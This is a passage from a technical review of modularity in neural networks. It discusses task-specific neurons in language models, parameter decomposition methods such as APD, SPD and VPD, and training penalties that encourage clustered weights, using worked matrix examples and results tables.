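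The controls here are weaker too. Shuffling the content and style labels reduced the ratios to about 1, which rules out a map that only memorises its training examples. In another control, the search failed to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from the digit's category, but no method could have separated them completely because the content determines the category. A bigger concern is that a linear map might be able to separate any two properties that vary independently in the pictures and leave some trace in the activations. An untrained network might also retain such traces, but none of the published controls tests one.

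Saha and colleagues also found that the style directions better predicted activity in early visual areas of the human brain, while the content directions better predicted activity in later areas. But resembling brain activity isn't evidence that a network uses these directions either. ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026) describes a study in which people and 17 language models solved the same pattern puzzles. The attention heads that best matched the people's brain signals were not the ones that mattered most to the models' performance. Removing an eighth of the heads, chosen for their role in working out the answer, lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than removing random heads did.

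### Task-specific neurons in language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used lesions in the largest study of task-specific neurons, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate these four kinds of task with different networks in the human brain.

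Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues scored every neuron almost the same way Arora and colleagues did for verb agreement, multiplying the difference in its activation between the two problems by its effect on the answer. For each task, they kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

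They then tested whether one task's neurons matter for another. While the model solved a problem from the second task, they replaced the activations of the first task's neurons with those from the other problem in the pair. The table gives the average overlap between tasks (as a Jaccard index) and the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, excluding the effect of a task's neurons on the task itself.

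| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average overlap was 12.9 percent for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for pairs in different domains. Lesions lowered performance by an average of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points between them. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and accounts for about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs, which raises the average. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within domains would be 19 points. The lesion result for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

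The separation between domains is also relative. Two tasks from the same domain share about 23 percent of their selected neurons (an index of 12.9 percent), and two tasks from different domains share about 6 percent (an index of 3.0 percent). Two random selections of this size would share only 0.1 percent, so tasks from different domains still share about 60 times as many neurons as chance would predict.

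The domains are less distinct when more neurons are selected. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5 percent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 percent, the overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent between them. In Qwen2.5-32B, lesions of that size lowered performance by 43 points within domains and almost 17 points between them. The specialised neurons are a small minority at the top of the ranking.

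The size of the effect also depends on the type of lesion. Giving a neuron its activation from the other problem removes information and pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When the team instead fixed the neurons at their average activation in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses in other domains were all around 0.6. The domains still differ, but the model evidently performs fairly well without the neurons that carry most of the signal.

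Tasks in the same domain also tend to have similar prompts. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two solved examples followed by a new case. Han and colleagues found that prompt similarity explained only part of the overlap. Grouping tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains with an agreement score of 0.78, where chance is 0, while grouping them by prompt text scored at most 0.39. After they controlled for their best text measure, domain still had a small but significant effect.

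Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that could do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. The analysis separated language from everything else but barely distinguished the three kinds of reasoning. They take this as evidence that the groups reflect real computation instead of vocabulary. GPT-2 is a rather weak control, because it usually favoured the same answer to both problems in a pair. The score identifies neurons that produce a difference between the two answers, and in GPT-2 there was little difference.

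Other studies found less clear divisions. Han and colleagues report that AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging to look for neurons that respond more to language than to a control. Lesioning these neurons confirmed that they matter for language, but the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. For four of the six tasks compared earlier in Gemma-2-2B, removing another task's neurons did about ten times as much damage as lesioning one domain did to another in Han's study, although the models, tasks and lesions all differed.

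*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models integrate reasoning about other people's beliefs and desires with pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what someone implies in context. Han and colleagues did not compare these two abilities, and their eight language tasks cover only grammar, word forms and word meanings. Language might look less separate from social reasoning if the tasks included hints or sarcasm.

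### Why separate activity does not mean separate weights

None of these studies shows that the weights divide in the same way as the functions. The rotated pair of neurons makes the reason clear. Suppose the next layer also has two neurons and stores $a$ and $b$ in the same rotated form, and ignore the activation function for simplicity. If the weights pass on both numbers at full strength, the weight matrix is

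$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each neuron connects to only one neuron in the next layer, so the graph splits into two perfect clusters with an n-cut of zero. Yet both clusters carry a mixture of $a$ and $b$. Now suppose the network passes on $a$ at full strength but $b$ at only a fifth of its strength. The matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

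The best division into two clusters now has an n-cut of 0.8, not far below the 1.0 for completely even weights. In both networks, $a$ and $b$ never interfere, and lesioning the right direction would give a perfect double dissociation. So functions can be equally separate whether the weights form clean clusters that don't match them or almost no clusters at all.

The groups in language models consist of whole neurons, so rotation isn't the difficulty there. But Han and colleagues chose neurons for their effect on an answer and did not measure the weights between them. Two neurons can contribute to the same sum without being connected, for example because they are in the same layer. The score also cancels anything both problems in a pair require. A neuron that signals "the answer is a number" is equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so it gets a score of zero even if arithmetic depends on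 it, while weight clustering still assigns it to a cluster.

Separate functions may also need strong connections between them. Lange and colleagues give the example of a cluttered scene, where identifying an object helps a network locate it and vice versa. Han and colleagues found language neurons in both early and later layers, while reasoning neurons were concentrated in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the language neurons parse the problem and pass the result on. If so, a weight-based method could reasonably cluster a grammar neuron with the arithmetic neuron it feeds, even though lesion experiments would place them in different domains.

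Researchers could use Wang's method to check directly whether Han's neurons in the same domain have stronger links than neurons matched for layer and total weight. The method measures how strongly one component of a transformer writes to the directions that another reads.

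## Splitting the weights themselves into components

Clustering can't represent a neuron that takes part in two computations. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by writing every weight in the network as a sum of numbers, one from each component, so a neuron or even a single connection can belong to several components.

If $\theta$ is a list of all the network's weights, the decomposition is

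$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

where each parameter component $P_c$ is a list as long as $\theta$, often consisting mostly of zeros. Countless sets of lists would add up to $\theta$, so Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three aims. The components should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality), and each should be as simple as possible (simplicity). Treating the whole network as one component would be faithful and minimal but not simple. Treating every weight as its own component would be faithful and simple, but the network would need a huge number of them for each input.

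Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. It might store this fact in many neurons across several layers, but a single component could still contain all the relevant weights. When the input has nothing to do with the sky, removing that component should leave the output unchanged.

### Two computations in one small matrix

Suppose two neurons feed into two neurons in the next layer through the weights

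$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

where each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron in the next layer. The best division of these four neurons into two clusters has an n-cut of 1.03, about the same as for completely even weights, so a graph cut finds nothing. But the matrix is also a sum:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

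Both parts are rank-one matrices, so each computes one weighted combination of its inputs and outputs the result along one direction. One part adds the two activations and sends the sum mainly to the first neuron of the next layer, while the other subtracts them and sends the difference mainly to the second. Each part uses all four neurons and all four connections.

Now suppose the two activations are always either equal or exactly opposite. When both are 1, the adding part produces (6, 2) and the subtracting part produces zero. When they are 1 and −1, the adding part produces zero and the subtracting part produces (2, 6). So the network needs only one of the two parts for any given input.

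The weights alone don't determine this split. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, would separate the columns of $W$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This split is just as faithful and simple, but the network needs both parts for every input. Parameter decomposition therefore has to take the inputs into account, unlike weight clustering. Braun and colleagues also point out that singular value decomposition can't return more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so it would miss some of the computations in a network that uses superposition.

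### Choosing components by attribution

The method from Braun and colleagues, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with random components and trains them. For each batch of inputs, it does the following:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
2. Add up only the components with the highest estimates, an average of $k$ per input, and run the network with this sum as its weights.
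3. Adjust the components so that the reduced network's output gets closer to the original's.

If $f_\theta(x)$ is the original output for input $x$ and $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of the selected components, the three aims become three losses:

$$L_{\text{faithful}} = \text{MSE}\Big(\theta, \sum_c P_c\Big), \qquad L_{\text{minimal}} = D\big(f_\theta(x), f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{simple}} = \sum_{c\ \text{selected}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

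MSE is the mean squared error, $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$ in layer $l$. A rank-one matrix has only one non-zero singular value, so when $p$ is below 1, the simplicity loss favours components that have low rank and span few layers.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks where they could work out what the components should be. One was the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, which compresses five features with a 2-by-5 matrix. Each feature uses only its own column, so there should be five components with one column each. APD found them, although they were about 10 percent too small.

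A harder test used a network that receives 100 numbers and has to return $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each. Its hidden layer has only 50 neurons, so it spreads each function over several neurons, and each neuron helps compute several functions. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. Removing half of the components raised the error only a little if the ones for the active inputs were kept, but much more if those were removed too. Some components also contained part of a second function. In a version with the neurons split between two layers, APD also found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

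### Random removal instead of attribution

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identified three faults in APD. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, the researcher has to guess $k$ in advance, and gradients often give a poor estimate of the effect of removing a component.

Their replacement (SPD) saves memory by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which later steps can combine into full components:

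$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Here $v_c$ is the direction a subcomponent reads and $u_c$ is the direction it writes. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns.

SPD replaces the gradient estimates with a test. For every subcomponent, a tiny extra network predicts its causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, for the input $x$. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1:

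$$W'(x) = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c \sim \mathcal{U}(g_c(x), 1)$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. If its importance is 0, it can end up anywhere from fully on to fully off. The total loss is

$$L_{\text{SPD}} = L_{\text{faithful}} + \beta_1 D\big(f(x \mid W'), f(x \mid W)\big) + \beta_2 L_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$$

where $L_{\text{layerwise}}$ repeats the comparison of outputs with random multipliers in one layer at a time. The last term pushes every importance towards zero, while the comparisons of outputs push it back up for subcomponents that the network needs. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* likens this to Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower without making it fall.

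In the small matrix, when both activations are 1, multiplying the subtracting part by any $m$ still gives (6, 2), so its importance can be zero. If the parts are instead the two columns, multiplying the second by $m$ gives $(4 + 2m,\ 4 - 2m)$, which is correct only when $m = 1$. Both columns must therefore have an importance of 1, which makes the last term in the loss about twice as large as it is for the first split.

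Testing many combinations of removals also stops the method from producing overly specific parts. Suppose a layer passes two numbers on unchanged. Someone could describe it with ten rank-one parts that read and write along ten evenly spaced directions, plus a remainder that makes the total correct. For an input along one of those directions, that part alone gives the right output, so the description looks very sparse. But with other combinations of the remaining parts switched on, the output can range from −3 to 5 times the correct value. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a layer like this into the toy model of superposition. APD failed on this network, while SPD used only two of the 20 subcomponents available for the layer, the minimum for two dimensions.

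On the original toy model, SPD also largely removed the shrinkage. The table compares the subcomponents with the true columns in direction and size, and a perfect match would score 1 on both.

| Network | Method | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 numbers | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 numbers | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 numbers | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
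| 40 features in 10 numbers | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

The two methods gave different results for the network with 100 functions. Both split the hidden layer's input weights by function, but APD also split the layer's output weights into about 100 components. SPD found 50 subcomponents in the output weights that worked together on every input, which amounts to one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because Braun and colleagues had chosen a poor value for $k$.

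SPD has a similar weakness. If the penalty on importance is too high, it also splits the outgoing weights into roughly one part per function. In the experiment where this happened, the output error rose, which showed that something was wrong. Neither team had been sure beforehand what the outgoing weights should look like, so even a toy model doesn't always have an answer that researchers can check.

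### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete but very small language model. The transformer has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the team trained it on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and perceptron layers, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

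Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) makes two main changes to SPD. One is to add a search for the multipliers that do the most damage, within the limits set by the predicted importances, and to train the subcomponents to withstand them. SPD's random removal rarely finds the worst combination of subcomponents to remove, and decompositions trained with it alone could do worse than random guessing when someone chose the combination deliberately.

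The other change is a penalty on subcomponents that the model uses often. A rank-one matrix can still contain two unrelated computations, and the team saw subcomponents that did one job when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative, much like the two poles of a neuron in Cammarata's audit. If $s_c$ is the total importance of subcomponent $c$ over a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to

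$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

A subcomponent that is fully important on eight tokens contributes 25.4 to this sum. Two subcomponents that are each important on four of those tokens contribute 18.6 together, so splitting the computations reduces the penalty. The ordinary importance penalty is the same either way.

For each matrix, a remainder is added to the components so that the total exactly equals the original weights, and another loss keeps this remainder small. The remainder's importance is defined as zero, so the search can also switch it on or off.

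VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available and used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 of those in use, or about 2 percent, were important for any one token.

| Layer | In use | Important per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

### How much of the model they capture

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model still predicts new text with only some of the subcomponents on. They also found the point in training at which the original model had reached the same error. Every row except the top one leaves out the remainders.

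| Subcomponents used | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random multipliers | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents raises the error by 0.23, so the model typically gives the correct next token about 20 percent less probability. That is a moderate loss for removing 98 percent of the subcomponents in use, but the resulting error is as high as the full model's was after about an eighth of its training. The description is weakest for what the model learned after that point, which probably includes its subtler abilities.

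The reduced model also can't run by itself. The network that predicts importance takes the original model's activations in every layer as input, so the full model has to run first to determine which subcomponents to keep.

Deliberately chosen removals do far more damage. The KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's (zero if they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, by which point the predictions were useless. The search could only weaken subcomponents that VPD had labelled at least partly unimportant, so many of those labels are true only for some combinations of removals.

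Bushnaq and colleagues reply that perfect robustness is the wrong goal. In a model with superposition, every inactive computation adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels. A thorough enough search can prevent this cancellation by keeping all the parts that push the output one way and removing those that push it the other way, even though the model hardly uses any of them. Their evaluation limits this by making the search use the same multipliers for every text in a batch. The noise problem is a good reason not to demand complete robustness, but nobody knows how much is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues expect a better method could achieve substantially more.

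### What the subcomponents do

Many subcomponents have a role that is easy to name. In the second layer, one that helps produce attention keys responds to the word "it", and another responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. A subcomponent that helps produce queries responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier.

When the model reaches "is", the subcomponents for "it" and for these verbs together direct attention back to "it", which helps the model distinguish phrases like "it is likely" from "she is likely". The mechanism is crude, since it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

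Most attention subcomponents span several heads. One pair of subcomponents, important on nearly every token, makes the model attend to the last few tokens. Removing its query half sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. A method that treats each head as a single unit, like Wang's map of the links between heads, could not isolate this computation.

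The team also traced complete predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One pathway carries information from "princess" to "lost" that the subject is female, and removing a subcomponent near its end changes the top prediction to "his". Another pathway detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Some steps are harder to interpret, such as a subcomponent in the first pathway that responds to women's names but also to apparently unrelated scientific text.

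The team looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction and found six, which together gave "her" a probability of 0.895. When a search chose how strongly to switch on the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set trained to withstand such a search needed 150 subcomponents and gave "her" a probability of 0.443 when tested this way. The six are enough to produce the word, but they do not include whatever normally suppresses other predictions.

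In a forum post announcing the study, the team argues that this casts doubt on the parts that most other methods find. Class masks and circuits usually have to work only when everything outside them is off or fixed, which is one of many possible combinations. The criticism is fair when researchers claim that the rest of the network doesn't matter, but less serious when they claim only to have found an important pathway, because the combinations that break a small circuit may never occur in the running model.

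As a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that is active at the start of text emoticons such as ":)" and changed its writing direction to favour the letter "o", to make the model write surprised faces. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. A standard fine-tuning method did better when it had 947 examples to learn from. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on text in general. The team describes the task as cherry-picked, because the model had an unusually clear set of subcomponents for emoticons.

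### Comparison with methods that split activations

The main alternative is the transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce what a perceptron layer does while keeping only a few of its own features active. A per-layer transcoder replaces one layer, while each feature of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the output of several layers. Unlike parameter components, these features aren't part of the original network.

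When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four perceptron layers at once, VPD gave more accurate predictions than transcoders with the same number of active parts. However, the comparison gave VPD an advantage, because it was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer separately.

The team therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions. Some received the original model's activations, and others received activations that included errors from earlier transcoders. The best transcoders beat VPD when tested on the type of input they were trained on. With 16 active features per layer, for example, transcoders given the original activations raised the prediction error by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. When the same kind of transcoder received activations containing earlier errors, it raised the prediction error by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD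 raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 across all settings.

The transcoders had evidently learned both to imitate the layers and to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. This is the best evidence that VPD stays closer to the original computation, and it matters more than which method has the lowest error in a single setting.

To test interpretability, the team gave another language model several texts that activated a subcomponent or feature and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the team ignored importances below 0.1. They did better than features from transcoders trained on the final predictions.

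Larger transcoders also tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features depends on the size the researcher chooses. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half or four times the usual number available. (This count uses a different cutoff from the 9,972 above.) The stable number is good evidence that VPD doesn't keep splitting the weights into finer parts when more subcomponents are available.

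A more direct test of splitting is less convincing. In this test, two parts match if the directions they write in have a cosine similarity above 0.5. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57 percent of features had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7 percent of subcomponents when the smallest VPD decomposition was matched with the largest. But even between two VPD runs of the same size, the best match has an average cosine similarity of only 0.48, which is below the threshold. The low VPD percentage could therefore reflect a lack of matches between the decompositions rather than a lack of splitting.

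### Grouping subcomponents into larger modules

A rank-one subcomponent in a single matrix is much smaller than what most people would call a module. The subcomponents for "it" and "is" are useful only together, and a module might include dozens of subcomponents across several layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues wrote an algorithm that merges subcomponents the model tends to use together. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and looks for the division with the lowest cost,

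$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is how often group $i$ is important and $r_i$ is how many subcomponents it contains. Fewer groups make it cheaper to specify which ones are active. But if a group contains parts that the model seldom uses together, the cost includes parts that aren't needed. For example, with 10,000 groups and $\alpha = 20$, merging two equally common subcomponents lowers the cost if each is important at least three-quarters of the times the other is.

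Some of the resulting groups make sense, such as one containing three subcomponents from two attention layers that all respond to opening angle brackets. But the team did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, and hardly used the groups because most subcomponents were easy to interpret individually. The algorithm counts subcomponents as related only when they are important at the same token, so it would probably miss the link between "it" and "is", because each acts at its own word.

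Large modules in this model therefore remain mostly unexplored. The groups also reflect how often the model uses subcomponents together, not how strongly those subcomponents connect, so even groups that worked well could not show that a module is structurally separate.

### Whether the components belong to the network

The importance penalty rewards sparse descriptions, so VPD might impose sparseness that the network doesn't have. Bushnaq and colleagues respond that VPD assumes less than transcoders do, because every combination of subcomponents is a possible set of weights for the original network, whereas a transcoder can compute things that the original layer could not. VPD also requires the rest of the weights to be removable in many combinations, a test that an invented description would usually fail.

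They assume, however, that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. They also acknowledge that few active weights and a low rank are only proxies for a simple computation. Their traced pathways show how strongly one subcomponent affects another on a particular text, but not how several interact in a neuron's activation function. Decomposing an untrained copy of the model would help show how much of the sparsity comes from training and how much from the method.

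The decomposition also produces different parts from run to run. The team repeated it with five random starts and measured how closely each part matched its nearest counterpart in another run, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Parts compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, grouped components | 0.32 |
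| Transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer | 0.61 to 0.81 |

The similarity figure for whole subcomponents understates how well the runs agree, because two rank-one matrices whose read directions and write directions each match by 0.5 match by only 0.25 overall. The figure was 0.01 before training, so the runs do find related subcomponents, but these are far from the same, and ordinary transcoders agree much better.

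Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than agreement. That could be true, and a description can be useful without being unique. But if many decompositions are equally faithful, that weakens the claim that VPD finds the network's own parts. If two runs divide the same computation differently and pass the same tests, a researcher has no reason to treat either division as the real one.

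The results also depend on settings. SPD needed less tuning than APD, but the team advises anyone applying VPD to a new model to expect extensive tuning of the importance penalty and two learning rates. If the penalty is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once, and if it is too high, the reduced model predicts badly. The published training guide makes tuning easier, but it offers no way to tell which of several reasonable settings gives the right components.

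The computation required is another obstacle. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. The team still describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" to models that people care about. The largest model in Goodfire's later study of neurons has 35 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the model the team decomposed.

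## Training networks to be modular

Clustering and parameter decomposition are methods for finding parts in a trained network. Researchers can instead change the training so that separate parts form. This usually lowers accuracy or requires more data or computing power, and the parts aren't always easier to understand.

### Penalising eigenvalues

Filan added a penalty to the training loss that pushes a network towards a low n-cut. The penalty uses eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, which change smoothly with the weights. The n-cut itself is hard to use in training because it depends on which cluster each neuron belongs to, and cluster assignments change in jumps.

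The eigenvalues, in order of size, are $\lambda_1 \le \lambda_2 \le \dots$. A graph with $k$ disconnected pieces has $k$ zero eigenvalues, one for each piece. Each corresponds to assigning 1 to the neurons in that piece and 0 to all others. If $\lambda_k$ is small but not zero, there are $k$ independent ways to assign numbers to the neurons so that strongly connected ones get nearly equal numbers. This is possible only if the graph has $k$ regions with weak connections between them.

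The Cheeger inequalities make this precise. For two clusters, let $h$ be the lowest achievable share of connection weight that leaves the cluster with the smaller volume. Then

$$\frac{\lambda_2}{2} \le h \le \sqrt{2\lambda_2}$$

The best n-cut is at most $2h$, so an eigenvalue of 0.005 guarantees an n-cut of 0.2 or less. The guarantee is weaker for larger eigenvalues. In the tidy six-neuron network, $\lambda_2$ is 0.18, which guarantees only an n-cut below about 1.2, although the best n-cut is actually 0.18. Filan cites a 2014 proof of a similar bound for more clusters.

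Training also needs to know how each weight affects the eigenvalue. If $f$ is the eigenvector for $\lambda_k$, scaled so that $f^\top D f = 1$, and no other eigenvalue equals $\lambda_k$, the effect of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \lambda_k}{\partial A_{ij}} = (f_i - f_j)^2 - \lambda_k\,(f_i^2 + f_j^2)$$

This is positive when the two neurons have very different numbers and negative when their numbers are equal. The penalty therefore weakens connections between emerging clusters and strengthens those inside them.

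Calculating eigenvalues takes a lot of compute for large networks, so Filan used perceptrons with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and images of digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Filan trained ten networks with a penalty on $\lambda_2$, $\lambda_3$ and $\lambda_4$ and ten without it. The training also fixed each neuron's scale, so rescaling alone couldn't lower the penalty.

| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Passed shuffle test | Test accuracy |
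|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

In the pruned networks, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 and test accuracy from 93.4 to 89.6 percent. The error rate rose by more than half, from 6.6 to 10.4 percent, although Filan describes the loss of accuracy as small. The shuffled copies' n-cut also fell, by 1.12, so most of the improvement came from the sizes of the weights rather than from which neurons they connect. Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the shuffled copies clustered better than the networks did.

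Even in the most clusterable networks, about 46 percent of the average cluster's connection weight went to other clusters. Filan measured only how separate the clusters were, so nobody knows whether the penalty made the clusters' functions clearer.

### Starting with clusters

A method that takes less compute changes only the starting weights. Filan gave each hidden neuron one of $c$ tags at random, then multiplied weights between neurons with different tags by a number $\beta$ below 1, and weights between neurons with the same tag by $1 + (1-\beta)(c-1)$. This keeps the average size of the weights the same. With ten tags and a $\beta$ of 0.6, weights within a tag are multiplied by 4.6, so they start with about 46 percent of the total weight instead of 10 percent.

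Perceptrons initialized this way ended up more clusterable, especially after pruning, and lost no test accuracy. The method increased clusterability much less in small convolutional networks and in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. Filan used a $\beta$ of 0.8 for these networks, so connections within a tag started with only 28 percent of the weight. This weaker initial clustering may explain some of the difference.

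The tags are assigned at random before the network sees any data, so a cluster that survives training need not match any part of the task. It may have survived only because nothing in training pushed the network to remove it.

### Rewarding separate blocks

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, an earlier version of their study of enmeshed clusters, avoid eigenvalues by choosing the clusters in advance. They divide the input and output neurons of each chosen weight matrix into $k$ blocks of equal size, then train the network to minimise

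$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda \sum_u C_u$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $C_u$ is the share of squared weight in matrix $u$ that lies inside matching blocks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. Arbitrary blocks worked as well as blocks found by clustering, presumably because neurons in a layer are interchangeable before training.

The method separates clusters very well. Fine-tuning the language model Pythia-70m for two passes over the data raised $C$ from 0.60 to 0.98 with two clusters and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. A one-layer transformer whose components were all completely divided into clusters learned to add numbers modulo 113. Golechha and colleagues report no loss of performance in the models they tested.

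To find out what the clusters do, they trained a small convolutional network with four clusters on CIFAR-10. They ran it with only one cluster switched on, and then with only that cluster switched off. One cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognising deer, and another for trucks. A third mainly recognised ships but also helped with airplanes and birds. They suggest this is because all three have a pointed front, but the blue backgrounds that Csordás and colleagues noticed in their mask experiments are at least as plausible an explanation.

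These results need some caution, because a cluster that labelled every picture a deer would also look sufficient for deer. The accuracy figures are also probably for the training pictures, since they are above 95 percent for every class, and a network with one convolutional layer of 16 channels could hardly reach that on new pictures.

Golechha and colleagues also pruned the network separately for each class and counted the parameters that were left. On average, the circuits in an ordinary network had 61.25 percent more parameters than those in the clustered network. Part of this difference may follow automatically from the clustering, because when four clusters are completely separate, three-quarters of the weights between two layers are zero and drop out of every circuit.

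The claims about specialisation changed between versions. The 2024 workshop paper and the first 2025 version reported disjoint, smaller circuits for different CIFAR-10 classes. The latest version, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, still reports smaller circuits but no increase in specialisation, and Zhang (2026) summarises the findings the same way in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. Golechha and colleagues had added a control that the earlier versions lacked, which showed that clusters in ordinary networks also specialise in certain classes, so the training made the clusters more separate but not more specialised.

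Their training also seems to have separated the clusters in GPT-2 small without giving them different functions. They fine-tuned the model with four clusters and tested each cluster alone on examples that the full model got right. About 30 percent of these examples needed more than one cluster in an ordinary fine-tuned model, compared with about 1 percent in the modular one. But for many examples, any one of three clusters in the modular model was enough, so those clusters could replace each other.

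Golechha and colleagues also argue that modular layers have less room for superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, so several small blocks hold far fewer in total than one large layer. Their argument relies on a lower bound of $e^{\varepsilon^2 n/8}$ directions for $n$ neurons, where $\varepsilon$ is the distortion allowed. With 64 neurons and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, this guarantees only about seven directions, although 64 exactly perpendicular ones exist. The bound is therefore too loose to be informative for layers as small as those in their convolutional network.

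### Noise that grows with activity

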